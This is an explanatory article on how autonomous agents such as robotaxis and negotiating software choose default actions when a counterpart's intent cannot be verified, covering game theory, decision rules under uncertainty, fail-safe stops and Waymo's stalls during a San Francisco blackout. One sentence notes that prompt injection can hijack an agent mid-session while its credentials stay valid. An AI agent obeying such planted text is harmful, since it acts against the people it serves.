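# Default actions for AI agents that cannot verify a counterpart's intentions

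## Meeting an agent whose intentions cannot be checked

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Such agents drive cars, negotiate prices and trade on financial markets. All of them meet people and machines whose interests differ from their own and whose next move they cannot check. Designers therefore have to choose a default action in advance, which is what the agent does when the evidence about the other party's intentions is inconclusive. Most of the vocabulary for discussing default actions comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

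Suppose two driverless cars from different companies reach a junction with no lights or signs at the same moment, on crossing paths. They have no radio link and no central traffic manager, either of which would help them coordinate. Many countries have a rule for this case, such as priority for whoever comes from the right, but neither car can check that the other will follow it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) explains that without signals or signs, drivers and automated systems have to work out for themselves whether, when and how to enter. Robotaxis from rival companies already get into standoffs on public streets, including a three-way one that Herger (2026) describes from a video in *First Robotaxi Triell*.

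### Identity, authority and intent

Each car might try to verify its counterpart's identity, authority and intent. A counterpart is the other party in an encounter, whether a person or a machine. Identity is who the counterpart is, such as which vehicle it is and which company's software it runs. Authority is what somebody has permitted it to do, and on whose behalf. Intent is what it will do next, or what it is trying to achieve.

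Engineers have decent tools for verifying identity and authority, the most basic of which is the signed credential. For example, a bank writes a short record stating that a certain agent acts for a certain customer and may spend up to $500, then signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the bank signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving AI agents credentials of this kind that are limited in scope and time and that the agents cannot pass on. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two versions built by payment companies. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's approval is a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants.

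Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that when one agent delegates to a second, and the second to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised the final act. A credential can prove this when there is only one step of delegation.

Intent is harder to verify than identity or permission, and better cryptography does not obviously help. A signature confirms something that is already true when the issuer signs, such as that a key belongs to a company or that a customer granted a permission. No one can sign a statement of what the counterpart will do in two seconds as fact, because it has not happened yet. Permission also leaves most of the choice open. A car with a valid licence to carry passengers may wait at the junction or cross it, and an agent with $500 to spend may offer $300 or $480.

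Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to infer anything about the purpose behind an action from a correct cryptographic proof. The same AI model can respond differently to the same input, so even identifying an agent perfectly does not make it predictable. An attacker can also take control of an agent mid-session by planting text in the material it reads (a prompt injection), while every credential stays valid. Some hardware can prove that an agent is running a particular, unmodified piece of code. A counterpart could read a ten-line script and predict its next action, but most current AI agents run on large language models, and knowing exactly which model is running is not enough to predict what the agent will do next.

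When an agent's intentions cannot be checked, its track record is better evidence than a credential. The two are different kinds of evidence, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps them in separate documents. The credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, and the profile makes a bounded claim about how reliable the agent is.

Papers on agent payments often describe ways to verify "intent", but the term can be misleading. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) uses it to mean the user's purpose for a transaction, which the system compares with what the user's own agent is attempting. A merchant can learn from such a check that the customer wanted shoes, but not whether the agent will walk away from the next price.

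### What the agent can do instead

An agent that cannot check its counterpart's intentions has to decide whether to yield or hold firm without knowing them. If it yields, it gives the counterpart what they are contesting, such as a gap in traffic, a better price or a disputed resource. Holding firm means keeping its course, price or claim and leaving the counterpart to adjust.

There are options in between, and each has a drawback. The agent can wait and watch what the counterpart does, but at a junction a waiting car looks just like a yielding one, and the counterpart may take the gap. It can ask the counterpart what it intends, but this requires a way to communicate and a reason to believe the answer. It can also withdraw, by reversing out of the street or cancelling an offer, but then it loses whatever it came for.

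An agent can also hand over to a person, but that person may not be close by. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes three robotaxis stuck on a dead-end street, with residents unable to drive out. Two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. A man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with them. All three cars belonged to the same company, so agents with a shared owner can still get stuck.

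### Four payoffs

Which option makes sense depends on what each outcome is worth. In a simplified version of the choice, each side either yields or holds firm, which gives four outcomes. The table shows the agent's own payoff in each.

| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | R | S |
| **Agent holds firm** | T | P |

R (reward) is my payoff when we both yield, S (sucker's payoff) when I yield and the other holds, T (temptation) when I hold and the other yields, and P (punishment) when we both hold. The names fit some encounters badly, so it is easier to remember who holds and who yields in each case.

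At the junction, T means crossing at once. R means that both cars brake and lose a moment before one of them moves off. S means waiting while the other car crosses, and P means a collision. The order from best to worst is T, R, S, P. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, define the game of chicken by this order. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each side prefers that the other yields, but both lose most if neither does. Traffic researchers also use this model. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes two vehicles at a junction without signals as players in a chicken game, each choosing to yield or go.

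The order assumes that when both cars brake, they quickly settle which one goes first. If both stay stopped, R can drop below S, because waiting for a car that moves is better than waiting while neither does. The game is then no longer chicken by the strict definition, but each car still does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

Swapping the last two letters gives the order T, R, P, S, which makes the encounter a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example with two partners in a joint enterprise, who can each put in high or low effort. High effort counts as yielding, since it gives the partner what the partner wants, and low effort counts as holding firm. If both work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker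 gets 8. So T is 8, R is 7, P is 6 and S is 5.

This swap reverses which choice is safe. In chicken, an agent that yields is sure of getting at least S, while one that holds firm risks the worst payoff, P. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst payoff is S, and an agent can avoid it by holding firm, which guarantees at least P. Giving way when in doubt is therefore cautious at a junction but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

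Knowing the counterpart's intent also matters more in chicken than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding firm leaves the agent better off whatever the counterpart does (8 against 7 if the counterpart works, 6 against 5 if it slacks), so a selfish agent would make the same choice even if it knew the counterpart's plans. In chicken, the right move depends on what the counterpart is about to do, which makes the game harder for an agent that cannot check.

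An agent may not know which game it is in. Suppose two agents are haggling over a used machine, where P is no sale and S is a sale on the counterpart's terms. If those terms are poor but still better than no sale, S is better than P and the game is chicken. If they are worse than no sale, P is better than S. The ranking can change during the negotiation as the price changes. P and S also describe only one side's payoffs. A heavy lorry and a small car at the same junction have different values of P, for example, and an agent usually knows no more about its counterpart's payoffs than about its intentions.

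### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns the highest payoff against a known policy. In chicken, the best response is to yield to a counterpart that holds firm, since S is greater than P, and to hold firm against one that yields, since T is greater than R. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to hold firm in both cases.

An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one for each side, in which every side is playing a best response to the others, so no side could do better by changing its policy alone. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, explains this as a principle of "no regrets", meaning that neither party wishes it had chosen differently after seeing what the other did.

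The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both hold firm, even though both would be better off if both yielded. Chicken has three. In one of them the first car yields and the second goes, and in another the roles are reversed. In the third, each side chooses at random, with a probability that depends on the four payoffs, and sometimes the two collide. (The same arithmetic gives the break-even belief, the probability that the counterpart will yield above which holding firm has the higher expected payoff.)

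In equilibrium, exactly one of the two cars should go, but equilibrium alone doesn't determine which. The payoffs can't break the tie if they are the same for both cars. The problem is worse if both cars run the same fixed policy and it ignores every difference between them, because then both go or both wait.

Sasidevan and Sinha think the standard analysis goes wrong in symmetric cases like this one. They argue that two equally rational agents in the same position will arrive at the same policy, so each should choose the policy that does best if both follow it. In chicken, this means always yielding if 2R is at least T + S, and otherwise choosing at random. Critics of earlier, similar arguments objected that those arguments turn two separate choices into one collective choice. Sasidevan and Sinha's argument has some force for two copies of the same program, and an identity credential could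 at least establish that the counterpart comes from the same fleet. The argument is much weaker when the counterpart is a stranger, because the agent would first have to know that the stranger reasons the same way.

### Why asking may not help

People at a junction wave each other through, and two cars with a radio link could do something similar. But economists call a message such as "I am going first" cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. After sending it, the sender can still do something else.

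Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and don't much care where, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, so the listener has good reason to believe it.

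In a game of chicken, "I am going first" passes only one of these tests. It is self-committing, because if the other car believes it and brakes, the speaker does best to go. But a car that secretly plans to yield also wants to be believed, because then both cars yield and it gets R instead of S. Since a bluffing car and an honest one would both send this message, the other car cannot use it to tell which one it is facing.

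With chicken payoffs, an offer to yield ("After you") deserves more belief than a threat to hold firm. A car that plans to go gains nothing by saying "After you", because a counterpart that believes the offer will also go, and the result is P. This reasoning fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where someone who means to slack wants the partner to believe "I will work hard" and has no reason to keep the promise.

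An agent still has some reason to consider what a counterpart says. Farrell and Rabin expect talk to help a good deal even in some games where it fails the self-signaling test, and they note that people seem to lie less than the theory suggests. It is unclear whether that holds for software written to win. Two-way talk can also lead to what they call the "sidewalk shuffle", in which both sides announce incompatible plans and the announcements cancel out, leaving them where they started.

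### Two opposite worries

Always yielding is a simple, cautious default at the junction for an agent that can neither verify intent nor rely on talk, but other people can exploit it once they learn about it. Georgiou, writing mainly about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, observes that an opponent who knows a player's strategy always has an optimal counter-strategy. In chicken, the counter-strategy to a known yielder is to hold firm every time, so the counterpart gets T and the yielder gets S in each encounter. Driverless cars are especially exposed to this because a fleet runs the same software everywhere, so a driver who discovers that one car always brakes can expect the others to do the same.

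The other simple default, always holding firm, works well as long as counterparts know about it and give way. A party in a game of chicken may therefore try to show that it can no longer yield, a move known as commitment. But every company has the same reason to build a car that holds firm. When two such cars reach the junction together, neither brakes, because each was designed on the assumption that the other would.

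## Calculating when yielding beats holding firm

In a single encounter, an agent can use the four payoffs and an estimate of how likely the counterpart is to yield to calculate whether yielding or holding firm is better. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs.

### The break-even belief

Let p be the probability that the counterpart yields, so that it holds firm with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by these probabilities:

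- Holding firm: pT + (1 − p)P
- Yielding: pR + (1 − p)S

The same p appears in both lines because the calculation assumes that the counterpart's choice does not depend on the agent's. Holding firm is better when the first line is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

p(T − R) > (1 − p)(S − P)

T − R is what the agent gains by holding firm if the counterpart yields. S − P is what it loses by holding firm if the counterpart holds firm too. Solving for p gives:

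p > (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]

The right-hand side is the break-even belief.

The formula only works if both differences are positive, as they are in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma S − P is negative, but the agent doesn't need p there because holding firm dominates yielding: it has a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, and says the hard part is choosing between actions when neither dominates. So the agent should first compare the two actions against each possible choice by the counterpart, and use the formula only if each action does better against one of those choices.

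### A junction and a sale

We can measure each outcome at the junction in seconds of delay. Crossing immediately adds no delay, braking together adds 3 seconds, and waiting for the other car adds 5. We assume a collision is as bad as a 1,000-second delay.

In the second example, two agents are negotiating a sale. The most the buyer would pay is $10 more than the least the seller would take, so a sale creates $10 of gains. If both compromise, each gets $5. If one holds firm and the other gives in, the firm one gets $8 and the other gets $2. If both hold firm, there is no sale and neither gets anything.

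| | T | R | S | P | S − P | T − R | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction (seconds) | 0 | −3 | −5 | −1,000 | 995 | 3 | 0.997 |
| Sale (dollars) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

Both encounters are games of chicken. *Bargaining Tactics* (Miller, 2005), a set of course notes, uses one payoff table for drivers, buyers and sellers, and unions and employers. The outcomes run from "Win" through "Compromise" and "Lose" to "Punishment". Their order is the same in every case, but the break-even belief depends on the gaps between the payoffs, which differ enormously from case to case.

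Suppose that nine counterparts in ten yield. Crossing then loses the car an average of 100 seconds and braking loses it 3.2, so it should brake. At the same probability, the negotiating agent earns an average of $7.20 by holding firm and $4.70 by yielding, so it should hold firm. Giving both agents the car's default would lose the company an average of $2.50 per sale, while giving both the negotiator's default would crash the car in a tenth of these encounters.

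### When no probability can be defended

An agent that meets a new kind of counterpart may have no good estimate of p, but a rough range is sometimes enough. If the designer can say only that between 50% and 90% of counterparts yield, the car should still yield and the negotiator should still hold firm, because the car's break-even point of 0.997 is above the whole range and the negotiator's 0.4 is below it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead without knowing where in that range they fall.

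This doesn't help when the range includes the break-even belief, or when the designer can't rule out any value of p. Manski describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin picks the action whose worst payoff is best. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the action's payoff and the best payoff the agent could have got, given what the counterpart did.

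| | Worst payoff: yield | Worst payoff: hold firm | Largest regret: yield | Largest regret: hold firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction (seconds) | −5 | −1,000 | 3 | 995 |
| Sale (dollars) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Both rules lead the car to yield at the junction, but they lead to different choices in the sale. Under maximin the agent yields, which guarantees $2. Under minimax regret it holds firm, because it could miss out on $3 by yielding but only $2 by holding firm.

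Maximin leads to yielding in every game of chicken, however small the gap between S and P. Minimax regret leads to holding firm whenever T − R is larger than S − P, which is true exactly when the break-even belief is below 0.5.

Neither rule uses p explicitly, but in chicken each is equivalent to assuming a particular value for it. Maximin assumes the lowest value the designer finds credible, because both actions have lower payoffs when the counterpart holds firm. Minimax regret assumes the midpoint of the credible range. If that range is 0.2 to 0.7, maximin uses 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so the negotiating agent yields. Minimax regret uses 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the agent holds firm.

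Some agents can also randomise. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that with two actions, minimax regret always randomises under this kind of uncertainty, and that the largest expected regret is then the product of the two regrets divided by their sum. In the sale, the agent would hold firm 60% of the time, which cuts its largest expected regret from $2 to $1.20. A designer would probably reject randomising at the junction, because the car would drive at a counterpart of unknown intent about three times in a thousand to cut its largest expected regret from 3 seconds to 2.99.

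### Arguments for and against each rule

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. As Sunstein summarises it, the rule makes most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternative. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the second option looks sensible.

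The junction fits these conditions well because the car can gain a few seconds at most and might crash. The sale doesn't, because the agent's owner presumably cares about the difference between $5 and $8 and can accept getting nothing instead of $2.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against Rawls that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. Taken literally, it would keep a driverless car in its garage, because any trip might end in a crash. Gardiner answers that maximin should be applied only to realistic outcomes. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires some judgement of its probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

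Critics also say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when there are no probabilities, because the critics' examples depend on stating some. He grants that the objection could hold when the chooser knows that the chance of disaster falls within a low range, which is probably the more common situation for a company with driving records.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe another problem with maximin in infrastructure planning. If every option does worst in the same scenario, the rule considers only that scenario, even when the choice makes almost no difference there. Suppose the car's designer adds a third possibility, in which the other car is skidding and will hit the designer's car whatever it does. If being hit counts as a loss of 1,010 seconds when the car is standing still and 1,000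 when it is moving, maximin now favours crossing. It gives up a 995-second advantage against an ordinary driver who holds firm to save 10 seconds against a skidding one. Minimax regret still favours yielding, because its largest regret is 10 seconds, compared with 995 for crossing.

Planning for the worst case is also odd in a game of chicken. The rule suits games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because there the opponent wants the agent's worst outcome. Georgiou notes that the rule predicts behaviour poorly in other games. In chicken, a collision is the worst outcome for both drivers, so a rational counterpart is trying to avoid it too.

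Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the negotiating agent could also call in an arbitrator, which would leave it with $4 if the counterpart is holding firm and $1 if the counterpart was ready to compromise. The largest regrets are now $3 for yielding, $4 for holding firm and $7 for arbitration. The agent switches from holding firm to yielding, even though it rejects arbitration. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for projects could exploit this, and a counterpart in a negotiation could do the same by offering a decoy option. They also prove that any continuous regret-based rule that avoids this problem is equivalent to assigning probabilities and minimising the expected cost.

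Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the worst-case rule. The advantage is small, and minimising the average cost would by construction have done at least as well as either rule.

That suggests a third approach, treating all the possibilities as equally likely. In the sale this gives p = 0.5, so the agent holds firm. But the answer depends on how the designer lists the possibilities. If the designer separately lists two reasons a counterpart might hold firm (it has another buyer, or it is bluffing), p falls to one third and the agent yields. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, accepts that this is a problem but argues that every plausible rule shares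 it. He proves that no rule can be immune to such splitting and also satisfy four other attractive conditions. Maximin and minimax regret avoid the splitting problem only by violating some of those conditions. For example, both can rank two options as equally good when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better.

Manski concludes that a choice under this kind of uncertainty can be reasonable but not optimal. The case for minimax regret looks stronger in the sale, provided the designer fixes the list of options in advance. Sunstein suggests deciding whether to use maximin by weighing how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes against what the chooser gives up by avoiding it. In chicken, these two quantities are roughly S − P and T − R, so the designer can compare them without knowing p.

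### Bystanders and permanent harm

So far the payoffs have covered only the agent's own side. If a collision would also injure a pedestrian, P should include the injury. Doubling P at the junction to −2,000 raises the break-even belief from 0.997 to 0.9985, which halves the highest risk of meeting a counterpart that holds firm at which holding firm is still worthwhile, from 0.3% to 0.15%. In the sale, suppose the buyer is a hospital and a failed deal harms its patients by the equivalent of $10. P falls from 0 to −10 and the break-even belief rises to 0.8. The largest regret from holding firm is now $12, so the two rules no longer disagree and both lead to yielding.

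Yielding can harm bystanders too. If ten cars are waiting behind the agent's car, each second it loses also delays each of them by a second, so R falls to −33 and S to −55. The break-even belief drops to 0.966. The car should still yield to most strangers, but the acceptable risk is about eleven times what it was.

Bystanders also haven't agreed to run the risk. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should give worse outcomes more weight while still giving some weight to better ones. A simple way to apply this to chicken is to replace p with p² in the formula. The negotiating agent would then need p to exceed 0.63 instead of 0.4 to hold firm. Unlike maximin, this still lets it hold firm when p is high enough.

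Permanent harm affects the calculation mainly through the size of P. A thousand seconds is less than 17 minutes, which might account for a scraped bumper. If a collision takes a year off someone's life, P is about −31.5 million seconds, and the car should cross only if the chance that the counterpart holds firm is below about one in ten million. No agent can estimate a stranger's behaviour that precisely, so the car should yield whenever it has any real doubt. Yielding is also reversible, unlike a collision, because a car that has braked can cross a moment later if it learns more.

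### Errors in P

P is usually the hardest payoff to estimate because collisions are rare and the people who might suffer one disagree about how bad it would be. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, an early analysis of threats, Ellsberg (1968) stressed that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

At the junction, errors in P are easy to overlook, because the break-even belief hardly seems to move.

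| P (seconds) | Break-even belief | Acceptable chance that the counterpart holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.969 | 1 in 33 |
| −1,000 | 0.997 | 1 in 333 |
| −10,000 | 0.9997 | 1 in 3,333 |

The last column matters most. If the designer underestimates how bad a collision is by a factor of ten, the car will accept ten times the risk. The designer can check P by calculating the totals for a fleet. If p is 0.997 and the cars always cross, they save about 50 minutes in total over 1,000 encounters and have three collisions. If the designer finds that trade unacceptable, P is too close to zero.

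In the sale, small errors matter more. If the agent's owner has a fallback worth $1, the break-even belief drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and if walking away costs the owner $1, it rises to 0.5. The estimate of S can also be wrong. Miller notes that a player loses more by giving in when future opponents are watching. If this lowers S by $1, the break-even belief is again 0.25, and if it lowers S by more than $2, holding firm dominates.

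A negotiating agent may not know what a failed deal would cost its owner. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes how minimax regret can handle unknown payoffs by taking an action's largest regret over everything the user might want. If P could be anywhere from −$4 to 0, the largest regret from holding firm is $6 and from yielding still $3, so the agent should yield. Asking the owner about P before the negotiation could reverse that choice.

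### Counterparts that adapt

Maximin and minimax regret were developed for the kind of problem described in Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), where nature's behaviour doesn't depend on the player's decision rule. Drivers and traders, however, adapt when they learn which rule the other side uses. A car that crosses only when p is above 0.997 will brake almost every time. Once drivers notice, fewer of them will yield to it, so p falls and the same calculation supports braking even more strongly. In the sale, counterparts who learn that an agent always holds firm may give in more often or start walking away on principle, and we can't tell which from the formula.

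## Choosing a safe fallback action

The break-even calculation supports braking for almost any stranger at the junction, but it doesn't determine what the car should do after braking. The other car may wait too, the traffic lights may fail, or the software may be unable to interpret the scene. The car then needs a fallback action, which limits harm when an agent can't decide or continue. For a car, this usually means stopping. One car stopping on a quiet street does little harm, but a whole fleet stopping in a crowded city can do a great deal.

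### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes to its least harmful state when something goes wrong. A train's air brakes, for example, come on automatically if the hose between two carriages breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working with reduced capability. An airliner that loses an engine can't stop in mid-air, so its designers make sure it can reach an airport on the remaining engine.

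The choice between fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour depends on whether the agent has a harmless state and can reach it. A train can simply stop, because signals keep other trains away from it. A car stopped at the kerb is nearly harmless, but one that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. To reach the kerb, the car has to keep steering and monitoring traffic, possibly with a broken sensor, so a fail-safe stop usually requires some fail-operational driving first.

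An agent can also limit what it does instead of stopping completely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists temporary speed limits among the ways an automated driving system may respond to difficult conditions, alongside stopping, avoiding collisions and remote intervention. At the junction, a car could creep forward at walking pace, ready to brake. A negotiating agent could keep exchanging offers but sign nothing without its owner's approval. Both options allow some progress, but they require more of the system to work than a full stop does, so a car that can't detect pedestrians shouldn't creep forward.

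### The minimal risk condition

Regulators call the end point of a car's fallback the minimal risk condition. The current version of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The 2022 text of the EU regulation, which is in force with later amendments, has nearly the same definition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, widens the purpose to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss".

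UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The regulation for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement is still a draft and can't take effect before late January 2027. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

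The word "minimal" may be falling out of use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment from May that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the UN draft's tables with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. The new term is more accurate because a car can stop safely without being in the least risky place available.

Rules for self-driving cars leave a lot of freedom about where to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the UN draft, under which the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot, and these places differ greatly in how much they inconvenience everyone else. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a failing car will make a controlled stop, including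 how it will move away from active lanes where practicable and keep driving until it reaches a place where it can stop.

These rules mainly concern breakdowns. Under California's definition, the fallback begins when the driving system fails or when the car leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it is designed to handle. A car with working sensors that can't tell whether a stranger will yield meets neither condition, so it may wait for as long as the doubt lasts.

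### What a stop costs

In the junction example, yielding delayed the car by three to five seconds, assuming it soon moved off. If the car stays stopped, the harm keeps growing, and most of it falls on other people. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March. A cyclist is suing the company over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

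Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and it points to data showing that its cars cause fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but crash figures would miss most of the harm from these incidents, such as a blocked ambulance, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. Passengers can also be worse off in a car that won't move, particularly if someone is blocking it on purpose.

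California now collects reports of vehicle immobilisations, which its DMV defines as stops in an active lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives itself away doesn't count.

### The freezing robot problem

A working agent can also get stuck. Suppose a robot wants to cross a plaza 12 metres wide. Four people stand in a row across it, 3 metres apart, with the outer two 1.5 metres from the walls. The robot doesn't know where they will walk, so it draws a circle around each person covering everywhere that person could reach. If people might walk at 1 metre per second in any direction, each circle has a radius of 1.5 metres after a second and a half, and together the circles stretch from wall to wall. A robot that needs four seconds to reach the row will find every path unsafe, so it stays where it is. Waiting doesn't help,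 because its next predictions spread out in the same way.

The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They pointed out that a safe path usually exists, since people get through crowds all the time. They argued that better predictions of each person's movements wouldn't be enough, because in a dense crowd there may be no gap until people make room for one another. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the crowd together, so that the robot can plan on people stepping aside.

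The break-even formula also leaves out how others respond to the agent, but relying on their cooperation is risky. A robot that expects people to step aside will walk into anyone who doesn't, unless it can still stop in time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for an answer.

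The first lights failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

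Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is nearly two stops per car and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move.

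Waymo cautions that dark signals didn't cause all of these stops. Some may have come from erratic drivers, wider congestion, or routine events such as yielding behind a stationary vehicle. It adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. The number of stops caused by waiting for confirmation is therefore unknown.

However, the 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that drove on after half an hour would count the same as one that drove on after two minutes. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the company gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

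At Waymo, a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

### One rule across a whole fleet

Asking for confirmation and waiting is a sensible rule for one car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars follow it. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks about once an hour, so the workers get about 13 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, each car asks again after ten minutes of driving, so the fleet starts sending 80 requests a minute, twice what the workers can answer.

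The backlog grows until half the fleet is standing still. The workers can then just keep up with new requests from the 400 cars still driving, but each car waits about ten minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff would prevent this, although most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. Cutting requests by more than half would also prevent it, and marking a blackout region should have that kind of effect.

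This is a correlated failure, in which many parts of a system fail together because they share a cause. Human drivers also cope badly when traffic lights are out, but in different ways, and they don't all contact the same support service.

The cars share streets as well as staff. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but twenty stopped on the same few streets may block every route, and some of the cars stuck behind them will belong to the same fleet. Yielding therefore does more harm when more copies of the agent are yielding nearby. A designer who calculates S for a single encounter will underestimate it for days when many cars stop at once.

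Waymo's cars got stuck in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, this time without a citywide power cut. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, so an electric car can wait in place only as long as its battery lasts. Nobody reported any injuries.

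*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, to California's transportation secretary. Lurie wrote that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and ultimately brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted Waymo to share more operational information with the city and to prove it could handle such events before deploying cars at them, but he apparently did not seek a full ban. In its statement, Waymo said it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl, and promised to keep working with the city. The statement as Barmann quotes it doesn't explain why the cars stalled. The streets were already congested, so it is hard to tell how much of the standstill Waymo caused.

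Some new California requirements had taken effect three days earlier. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, manufacturers of lighter driverless cars must certify that emergency officials can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds. When an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This could keep more cars from entering a traffic jam, but cars already surrounded by traffic can't obey the instruction. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size or where it operates, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Those powers address correlated failure more directly.

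### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

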